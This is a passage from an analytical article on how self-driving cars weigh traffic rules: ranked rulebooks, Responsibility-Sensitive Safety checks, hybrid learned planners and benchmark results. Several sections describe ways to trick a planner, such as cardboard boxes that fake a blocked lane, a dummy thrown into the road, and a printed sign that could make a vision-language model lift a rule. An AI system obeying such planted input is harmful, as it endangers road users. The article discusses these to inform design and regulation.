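| Rules below "no collision", highest first | Salt ring | Parked truck | Slow van |
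|---|---|---|---|
| Solid line, lost time | Never leaves | Waits for the truck to go | Follows the van |
| Lost time, solid line | Leaves at once | Crosses at once | Crosses to overtake |
| Blocked by an obstacle, solid line, lost time | Never leaves | Crosses | Follows the van |
| No progress for 30 seconds, solid line, lost time | Leaves after 22 seconds | Crosses after 22 seconds | Follows the van |

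The first order has the same effect as a hard constraint in these cases. The second lets the car proceed, but the solid line then has almost no effect, because the car crosses it whenever that saves a second.

The third order comes from the 2019 example with the obstacle. It works for the truck and the van, but a car in the ring isn't blocked by an obstacle. Read literally, the blockage rule gives staying put a score of zero, so the line rule keeps the car where it is. The blockage rule has to measure whether the car is making progress, regardless of what is stopping it.

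The fourth order does that with the rule

w(x) = max(0, t(x) − 30),

where t(x) is the longest time, in seconds, that the car will have gone without progress if it follows path x. Suppose the planner looks 8 seconds ahead. Once the car has stood for 22 seconds, staying any longer would take t past 30, so w becomes positive for staying but remains zero for leaving. The car leaves.

A soft constraint could keep such a short-sighted planner in the ring forever, because the penalty for 8 seconds of waiting is always smaller than the penalty for crossing the line. Under the ranking, the size of each violation doesn't matter, so waiting even one second over the limit is worse than crossing the whole solid line. The ranking also avoids the risk that a growing penalty for waiting makes the car run a long red light, because the builder ranks the rule about red lights above the rule about progress,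 and the rule about solid lines below it.

But if saving a second outranks avoiding any amount of wrong-way driving, a rule against collisions is not enough protection. The last car in the queue of 23 Waymos on Brannan Street would have needed 36 seconds to pass the others. A planner that looks only 8 seconds ahead could predict no collision in those 8 seconds and pull out. So the rulebook also has to include a rule, ranked above progress, that the car must see enough empty road in the oncoming lane to finish the pass.

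A related rule would keep the car from relying on an oncoming driver to brake. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, uses one like it for merging onto a highway. Braking by the vehicle behind ranks just below collisions and above following distance and comfort. With these additions, an order for the truck and the ring might be:

1. Do not hit anyone.
2. Do not make another driver brake hard, and do not start a pass without a clear view to the end of it.
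3. Obey police officers, red lights and school-bus stop arms.
4. Do not go 30 seconds without progress, unless the vehicle ahead is in a queue.
5. Do not cross a solid line.
6. Do not lose time.

The fourth rule needs its "unless" clause. One of the 25 rules in the study by Hajieghrary and colleagues forbids standing almost still, and the recorded human drivers broke it in 35% of time steps, presumably because they were waiting at lights or in traffic. Without an exception for queues, a car would try to pass every queue that kept it waiting for half a minute.

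Much therefore depends on whether the car can recognise when each rule applies. It has to tell a parked truck from one waiting in traffic, and a police traffic break from an ordinary obstruction. If it fails to recognise the patrol cars on I-280 as police, the third rule doesn't apply, and the fourth gives it a reason to look for a way past them.

A ranking also can't determine which of two cars goes first. If two cars with this rulebook face each other beside a parked van, both may pull out once they have waited long enough and the road looks clear, and then both stop. For this reason, the protocol by Cai and colleagues combines an ordered rulebook with separate rules of precedence, though it guarantees progress only in sparse traffic.

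### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues write that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate. Human safety would be at the top, and nearly everything else would be open to discussion. Manufacturers would set the remaining priorities. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* also proposes a shared set of priorities for all companies, though their cars could still differ in driving style.

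In the Iowa State University article, Konstantin Slutsky describes a hypothetical law that puts avoiding harm to people and property first but doesn't specify whether keeping to the lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb. A manufacturer could rank those two as it liked, as long as both stayed below the first rule.

This division is easiest to apply where little is at stake. Whether keeping to the solid line ranks above getting past a stopped truck matters much more, and California's traffic code arguably settles that already, because it has no exception for stopped vehicles. If the state copied that text into its base priorities, a manufacturer could not rank progress above the line. Britain could rank progress higher, because its regulations contain the exception. Waymo says its cars cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck. If the rulebook were published, the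 company and the regulator would have to write down that the cars may do this. That would be good for the public, but it probably makes publication less attractive to companies.

The order of the rules can also favour the company over the people on the road. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues fed the research car's planner false data showing two vehicles appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. At 9.5 metres per second, and braking at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to swerve into the other lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake and a slower impact. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, the planner chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

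Under the second order, the car takes a harder impact to avoid blame. That may be the right choice, because the driver in the other lane had done nothing wrong, but a company's lawyers shouldn't be the ones to make it. Wongpiromsarn cites data showing that people disagree about the best way to drive, so public debate may not produce a clear answer.

### When a centimetre outweighs an hour

A strict ranking is flawed because even the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs the largest violation of a lower one. If staying off the line ranks above making progress, the car must wait an hour behind the truck rather than touch the paint by one centimetre. If progress ranks higher, the car must drive fifty metres on the wrong side of the road to avoid one second of excess waiting.

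The reply from Wongpiromsarn is to give each rule a threshold γ below which violations don't count. Where the outcome is certain, the score r(x) becomes

max(0, r(x) − γ).

If crossing the solid line counted as a violation only beyond 30 centimetres, a car could edge out just far enough to see past the truck, which it could not do under a hard constraint. Passing the truck would still be a violation, because it would take the car further over the line.

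Thresholds have side effects. All violations below the threshold count as equal, so lower-ranked rules decide between them. A car with a 30-centimetre allowance would therefore use it on every bend where that saved a little time. Behaviour can also change abruptly at the threshold. In one of Wongpiromsarn's examples, a car can avoid any risk to people on the pavement by braking to a stop or by moving one metre out of its lane. It brakes if the threshold for leaving the lane is 99 centimetres but moves over if the threshold is a metre. Someone still has to choose the threshold, although a distance in metres is much easier to discuss in public than a penalty weight.

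The approximate search by Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues tolerates small differences in another way, by accepting a path that is up to a set percentage worse on a high-ranking rule. This is meant to speed up the computation and would not help with the line. A path that stays inside the line scores zero, and any percentage of zero is zero, so crossing by even a centimetre still counts in full.

The Torc controller avoids the defect by giving up strict ranking. It multiplies each tier's weight by the square of the violation, so small violations add very little penalty. Coming one centimetre too close to the road edge adds the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by about 1 km/h, and ten centimetres the same as 11 km/h. These trade-offs seem reasonable, but they result from the choice of weights and units, which Hajieghrary and colleagues say they did not deliberately balance within each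 tier.

### Errors in perception

A rulebook ranks outcomes as the car perceives them, which makes some perception errors less serious than they are under hard constraints. A false solid line, such as Bridle's salt or a leftover roadworks marking, delays the car but can't trap it permanently if making progress ranks above not crossing the line.

Ranking the rules makes errors about the top rule more serious. If the perception system detects a person who isn't there, avoiding that person outranks every other rule, including those about solid lines and lanes, so the car may swerve across the road to avoid a shadow. Unless the top rule applies only above a minimum probability of collision, even a one-in-a-thousand chance would take priority over every lower rule.

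Wongpiromsarn deals with this by ranking paths according to risk. In the example with the people on the pavement, a car approaches them at 15 metres per second. There is a 0.1% chance that someone steps into the road whatever the car does. If the car slows gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some people take the slowing as an invitation to cross. The collision rule scores the square of the impact speed, which is 225 at full speed and 175 after gentle braking. The average scores are

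0.001 × 225 = 0.225 and 0.01 × 175 = 1.75,

so keeping the same speed looks safer. In the worst case, however, slowing down looks safer, because 175 is less than 225. The same top rule therefore favours opposite actions depending on whether the builder looks at the average or the worst case.

The later paper by Wongpiromsarn extends the method to handle errors in sensing and in estimating the car's position. Each rule gets its own measure of risk and acceptable limit. Once a path's risk is below the limit, reducing it further brings no benefit, and the planner moves on to the next rule.

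This works only if the probabilities are roughly right. The mapping network that drew side roads as straight was more confident when it made that mistake than when it drew the turn, so a risk calculation based on its confidence would underestimate the danger. The studies of ranked planners did not test for this problem, because Veer and colleagues assumed that the planner had correct information about the scene, and the Torc simulations gave the controller the true positions of everything around it.

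### Making a car break a rule on purpose

A rulebook could let someone trick a car into breaking a rule, whereas a car that never breaks rules can only be tricked into stopping. Two cardboard boxes beside a narrow lane made Apollo's planner treat the empty lane as blocked and wait. If the same width check fed a rulebook that ranked making progress above not crossing the solid line, the car would wait half a minute and then drive into the oncoming lane, even though its own lane was empty.

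Censi and colleagues claim that cars can safely learn some settings from data, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, even if someone has tampered with the data. The safety rules stay at the top, so a bad setting lower down can't override them. This argument is sound for the settings it covers, but the ranking doesn't protect against a false object in the road, because such an object changes the score on the top rule.

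An attacker who can trigger a rule can make the car break the rules ranked below it. Someone who fakes a blocked lane can get the car across a solid line, but not through a red light or into a vehicle that it has detected. A realistic dummy thrown into the road triggers the highest rule and could make the car break almost any other. The same danger exists without an attacker. Wongpiromsarn mentions an incident in Romania in which a Tesla steered around someone who had fallen in the road, entered oncoming traffic and hit a car.

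Builders can limit the effect of a fake blockage by ranking the progress rule as low as possible, directly above the rule against crossing a solid line, and by making the car wait before the progress rule applies. The two boxes would then delay each passing car by half a minute and make it drive briefly on the wrong side once it detected that the road was clear. They would no longer stop the car permanently, but the wait could still be long on a busy street, where the oncoming lane is rarely empty.

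## Learned drivers checked by fixed rules

Censi and colleagues estimated that a full rulebook would need about 200 rules, all of which engineers would have to write and rank. They can write far fewer if a learned planner does the driving and the rules only catch its mistakes. The planner can learn from human drivers how to get past a parked truck, while engineers can read and test the rules that prevent collisions.

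### One planning cycle

A hybrid car of this kind repeats the same steps several times a second.

1. The learned planner proposes one or more paths, with a speed at each point.
2. A separately written safety check tests each path against a short list of conditions. It accepts the path, repairs it (for example, by lowering the speed) or rejects it.
3. If several paths pass, a scoring step picks the best one.
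4. If none passes, a simple fallback takes over, usually braking in a straight line.

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, built a version of this design and published the code. Their system takes proposals from FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with some rule-based processing at the end, and PDM-Closed, which consists entirely of written rules. The check assumes that everyone else keeps the same speed and direction, and it rejects a path that would lead within two seconds to a collision the car would be at fault for. If both proposals fail, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

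The researchers tested it on 1,118 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives turned into simulations. The car caused 40 collisions without the check and 16 with it. The second planner improved the overall driving score but not safety, since either planner alone had about as few collisions under the same check (15 and 17). The fallback took over in only 0.12% of time steps, because when one planner's path failed the check, the other's usually passed.

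Le Large and colleagues examined each of the remaining 16 collisions. Ten were unavoidable for any planner (in five of these, the simulation started with the car already colliding or about to collide). Two were scoring errors. The other four came from noisy perception data and from the assumption that other vehicles keep a constant speed and direction.

Mosaic's check only accepts or rejects a plan, but checks that repair the plan are also common. UniAD is a well-known research system that learns every step from camera images to planned path. Its last step moves the path away from where it predicts other vehicles will be. The best-known written check for self-driving cars also mainly repairs plans, by limiting how the car may accelerate and leaving the rest of the plan unchanged.

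### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as the check

That check is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of rules from the first section, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It turns five common-sense rules into formulas:

- keep a safe distance from the car ahead,
- do not cut in recklessly,
- do not insist on your right of way,
- take care where you can't see,
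- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires the rear car to keep at least this distance:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B.

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

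Take two cars at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 behind and 8 ahead. The rear car covers 7.9 metres before it responds, by which time it may be doing 16.5 metres per second. It then needs another 34 metres to stop. The front car needs 14.1 metres, so the safe distance is

7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 ≈ 27.8 metres.

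If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car will never hit the car ahead if it always follows this rule, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than 8 or roll backwards. The car can calculate a separate limit for each vehicle around it and obey the strictest, so it doesn't have to consider every combination of vehicles. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a computer theorem prover to prove that the model prevents collisions for movement along the lane, and converts the model into program code for which the proof still holds.

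The chosen values determine how cautious the car is. The last column of the table assumes cars five metres long that all keep exactly the required distance.

| Values | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 27.8 m | 1,640 |
| Response time of 1 second | 42.9 m | 1,130 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 or harder | 16.5 m | 2,510 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 41.9 m | 1,150 |

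A company could make its cars look more efficient by assuming better brakes or gentler drivers ahead, but the proof no longer holds if an assumption is wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulation to set the values.

The other rules use similar calculations. For a pedestrian standing on a residential street, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the car must stay at least 50 centimetres away. In the study by Wan and colleagues, a pedestrian standing off the road could make Apollo's planner stop the car permanently. RSS would let the car pass at that distance, although 50 centimetres seems a small margin if the pedestrian is a child.

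RSS covers much less of the written law. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, describe it as covering the "implicit rules of the road", such as keeping a safe distance and not cutting people off. Speed limits and school-bus stop arms need separate rules. RSS uses traffic law mainly to determine who has priority. For example, a green light gives a car priority over cross traffic, but the car must still brake for somebody stuck in the junction.

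Mobileye also says that lane lines help establish priority, and that the fifth rule lets a car break the rules about lane lines and shoulders to avoid a crash if doing so causes no other crash. This exception doesn't cover going around a parked truck, because the car can avoid hitting it by stopping. RSS therefore lets a car cross a line in an emergency, but it doesn't settle whether the car may cross a solid line just to continue its trip.

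### What the companies disclose

Waymo, the chipmaker NVIDIA, Mobileye and the self-driving truck company Aurora all describe hybrids of some kind. Urmson's *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024) and Bagnell's *AI Alignment* (2024) give the most detailed accounts of Aurora's. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, the British developer Wayve and the truck developer Waabi as companies that instead use a single network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands.

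| Company | Learned part | Fixed part | Is the solid line in the fixed part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Perception, prediction and proposed paths | Validation layer for physical limits and traffic laws | Undisclosed |
| NVIDIA | Main driving system | A second, conventional system running in parallel | Undisclosed |
| Mobileye | A learned driving policy in the 2017 design; current design not described with RSS | RSS | As a sign of priority, which the car may override to avoid a crash |
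| Aurora | Most of the ranking of proposed paths | Rules such as stopping at red lights and staying on the roadway | Not mentioned |
| Tesla, Wayve | Everything from sensor data to steering, according to Axios | None mentioned | Undisclosed |

Waymo's safety layer is "fixed" only in a loose sense. In August 2026, Waymo described it as a separate, "AI-based" system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Learning might help the layer distinguish a parked truck from a queue of traffic. However, it is harder to prove properties of a learned check than of the RSS formula, and Waymo doesn't say which parts of the layer are learned.

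Waymo explains that its learned planner can be checked because the model outputs a compact description of the scene, including objects and the road layout, as well as a path. If a network produced only steering commands, there would be almost nothing to check them against. Bagnell makes the same point about Aurora's trucks, saying that engineers can write a rule like "don't depart the roadway" only if the software represents the roadway. That rule would not stop a truck from crossing a double line, because the line is in the middle of the roadway.

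Aurora also uses rules before the check. Its software proposes only paths that the truck can physically drive, and ranks them mainly by what it has learned from expert drivers. Written rules matter most for events that few expert drivers have met, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way on a motorway.

NVIDIA announced its system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as driver assistance, so a person still supervises. Soares reports in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the same pairing of a learned and a conventional system will run in an S-Class designed for future robotaxis. The learned system uses a model called Alpamayo, and NVIDIA says the model's latest version gives a written explanation with each path. This should help engineers tell whether a mistake began in perception or in reasoning. NVIDIA calls the conventional system a set of guardrails and has not published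 what they forbid.

A regulator would learn almost nothing from these documents about whether a Waymo or a Mercedes can get stuck behind a truck. The companies have some reason to withhold this information, because people could use a published rule against crossing lines to trap the car.

### Planners compared

Several recent studies compare planners in closed-loop simulation, where the car follows its planner's decisions and small errors can build up. In an open-loop test, the software only has to predict what the recorded driver did. The table combines results from Le Large and colleagues with some from *FlowDrive* (2025), which introduced the learned planner used in Mosaic. Scores run from 0 to 100. The interPlan test adds unusual events, such as crashed cars and roadworks, to nuPlan scenes.

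| Planner | Type | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | 93.8 | No result |
| GameFormer | Hybrid | 79.8 | 11.1 |
| PLUTO | Hybrid | 89.9 | 42.9 |
| FlowDrive\* | Hybrid | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Adding rules to FlowDrive raised its nuPlan score by almost eight points. *RAD-LAD* (2026) attributes the weakness of such planners to imitation, because those that only copy human drivers often fail to stay within safety limits once they control the car. GIGAFLOW's result supports this explanation. It learned without human data, by driving among copies of itself in simulation, and scored within half a point of Mosaic. GameFormer, which combines learning with rules, scored lower than every other planner on both tests, so adding rules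 does not guarantee a good result.

Mosaic is still bad at overtaking a parked vehicle, the situation that matters most here. In interPlan's ten scenes of this kind, it scored 27, hardly more than FlowDrive\* alone. PDM-Closed scored 9, probably because it only considers paths up to a metre to either side of the lane's centre line. Mosaic scored 82 where nudging past a parked vehicle was enough, but only 18 at roadworks. With ten scenes of each kind, a single scene can shift a score by up to ten points, but the gap between 27 and 82 is too large to be chance.

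The nuPlan scores may also overstate the benefit of rules. The other cars in that test follow a simple formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, which PDM-Closed extends. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced these cars with more realistic ones, the rule-based and hybrid planners lost points, while the learned ones gained. This weakens the case that hybrids drive better, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a planner is less safe, because the score also counts progress and comfort.

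All of those planners received the true positions of everything around them. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) instead kept UniAD's learned perception and replaced only its planner with one of sixteen textbook methods. The tests used HUGSIM, which renders realistic camera images from recordings of real drives and adds other cars, some of which deliberately steer at the test car.

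Nine of the sixteen textbook planners did better than UniAD's learned planner and seven did worse. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, below the 44.9 that WA-JEPA, a learned model, scored on the same scenes. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenes, while the best textbook planner hit it in 13. Using identical perception, the textbook planner completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, so those 31 crashes were due to UniAD's planner. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's against cars that steered at it.

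Look's planners also had trouble with stopped vehicles and lane boundaries. They can't distinguish a parked vehicle from one waiting in traffic when it is stopped in the middle of their lane, so they don't search for a path around it. In nuPlan, where the planners had a perfect map, the searched paths cut corners through the oncoming lane because the search didn't treat the lane boundary as a limit.

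### What belongs in the check

If the check includes the rule "never cross a solid line", a car with a learned planner will still get stuck behind a double-parked truck. The planner, trained on examples of thousands of drivers going around, proposes going around too, but the check rejects that path ten times a second until the truck leaves. The car waits just as long as one with no learning. Bridle's salt ring would also trap it. Retraining the planner would not help, because it already proposes the right path.

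A check that covers only collisions lets the car leave the ring and pass the truck. It can also let the car pass a stopped school bus, make an illegal U-turn or drive down a closed freeway lane, because these maneuvers usually don't hit anyone within the next two seconds. Le Large and colleagues acknowledge that their check ignores driving off the road or against traffic and leaves both to the scoring step.

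A two-second check can even let the car begin a bad pass. In the earlier truck example, the car moved at 5 metres per second, oncoming traffic moved at 13, and the car needed 90 metres of clear road. The two vehicles close only 36 metres in two seconds, so the check would let the car pull out with an oncoming vehicle 40 metres away. A moment later, it would reject every path that continues the pass, and the car would fall back on braking. Braking is a good fallback only where the car can safely stop, and here it would stop in the oncoming lane.

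RSS does somewhat better because it requires enough room for both vehicles to stop. With the same response time and acceleration as before, and braking of 4 m/s² for the car on the wrong side and 3 m/s² for the other, the required distance is about 50 metres. That prevents the crash but is still well short of 90 metres. The two vehicles could end up nose to nose beside the truck, like the Waymos that met at the Amazon van. This can only be prevented by a separate condition that the car can see far enough to finish the pass.

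A builder can also penalize crossing a line instead of forbidding it. Mosaic's scoring step multiplies a path's score by 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how far the path runs against traffic, and also lowers the score of paths that make little progress. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Behavior Planning and Motion Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a steep penalty for solid lines inside a conventional planner. With the values they plot, the penalty is zero at 1.5 metres from the line, about 360 at half a metre and nearly 10,000 at 10 centimetres, and it stays at that level if the car crosses. They also prefer penalties for red lights, because a hard constraint can make a car brake suddenly near the junction.

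These are soft constraints, so somebody has to choose the numbers. A ranked rulebook could serve as the check instead, rejecting a crossing only if another path avoids it without breaking a more important rule. Either check must determine whether the truck is parked, which takes more than simple geometry. Adding more such judgments makes the check more useful but harder to verify.

### Asking a language model about exceptions

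Language models might supply that judgment, since their training data includes the traffic code and a great deal of text about delivery drivers. Published work has so far mostly dealt with the related problems of translating the law, finding the rule that applies, and training a car to obey it.

Even translating traffic rules into formal logic is difficult. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes a system that used GPT-4 for this and got about 73% of the rules right. Newer models would surely do better, but a check with one in four rules wrong would be useless. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes a traffic scene and derives the legal requirements for it. One danger is that a search of the legal text returns the general speed limit when the car is in a work zone with its own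 lower limit.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) uses traffic rules to train a driving model. A second model describes the scene in the terms used by the written rules, and the driving model is rewarded for actions that comply. The share of rule tests it passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, cutting failures by two thirds. But the model is rewarded for obeying the rules as they were encoded. Unless the code includes an exception for parked vehicles, a better score would make the car more likely to wait behind the parked truck.

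Waymo comes closest to using such a model for exceptions on the road. A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini gives the planner hints about unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. It is also supposed to help with police hand signals. Waymo described this in August 2026. At the time, its cars were still running software that it later recalled because a car might not stay stopped for an officer, so the hints were evidently not enough to prevent that fault.

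According to Waymo, such models are too slow for real-time control and have a poor sense of space. Neither weakness matters much behind a parked truck, where the car has time to spare. A model could take ten seconds to decide that the driver has gone inside with a sofa, and the software could then lift the rule against crossing the line for that one truck. The collision check would stay in force, so if the model were wrong, the car would pass illegally but would still be forbidden to drive into anyone.

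This division of work seems sensible, although nobody appears to have tested it on a road. It would work better for the slow deadlocks, where remote staff now do much the same job, than for a police traffic break at freeway speed. It would also give attackers a new target, because a printed sign could make the model unlock the line.

### Leaving the check out

Supporters of fully learned driving can cite the truck and the 600 rejections a minute as evidence against fixed checks. The conditions in a check are also written rules, so sooner or later they will forbid sensible driving.

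Even RSS can prevent a car from changing lanes in steady traffic. At 15 metres per second, with the values used above, it requires 27.8 metres between the car and the vehicle ahead, and the same distance between the car and the vehicle behind. A car five metres long therefore needs a gap of about 61 metres, but drivers who follow one another 1.5 seconds apart leave only 22.5 metres. In such traffic, the check would never allow the lane change unless somebody made room. Assuming stronger brakes would reduce the required gap to 38 metres, which is still more than these drivers leave.

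Human drivers manage by noticing small cues, such as somebody slowing slightly to let them in. Urmson, who runs Aurora and defends fixed rules, uses this example to argue that no set of logical statements can describe good driving. GIGAFLOW's score suggests that a planner can learn to avoid most collisions without fixed rules to check it. A learned system may also improve as its makers add data and computing power, whereas a formula changes only when somebody rewrites it.

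The usual reply is that nobody can verify such a system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or about 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. A car with the same rate would still have a 37% chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident, so a clean record of that length proves little. They think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which a company would need about 30 billion miles to show. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of that. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the software changes.

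A fixed check avoids much of this problem because its proof remains valid no matter how often the company retrains the planner. Urmson argues that developers of fully learned systems will end up writing rules anyway. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so a network trained on their driving will too, and someone will have to patch its output. He expects that any system sold as "end-to-end" either is not fully learned now or will not remain so.

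Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has tried such systems, so his statement is some evidence against them. But as Axios points out, the standards Waymo wants for the whole industry would also protect its lead over newer rivals. The demand for 30 billion miles is also harsh, since regulators let people drive after a short test, and a car only ten times safer than people would save many lives.

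The reply is convincing for collisions, where a builder can state the requirement as a short formula and prove that the check enforces it, but much less convincing for the rest of traffic law. Waymo's cars had a validation layer that covered traffic laws when they drove into closed freeway lanes in October and November 2026. Waymo hasn't explained why the layer allowed those paths. Perhaps it had no rule for cones across a lane, or perhaps the perception system never reported the closure, in which case such a rule wouldn't have helped.
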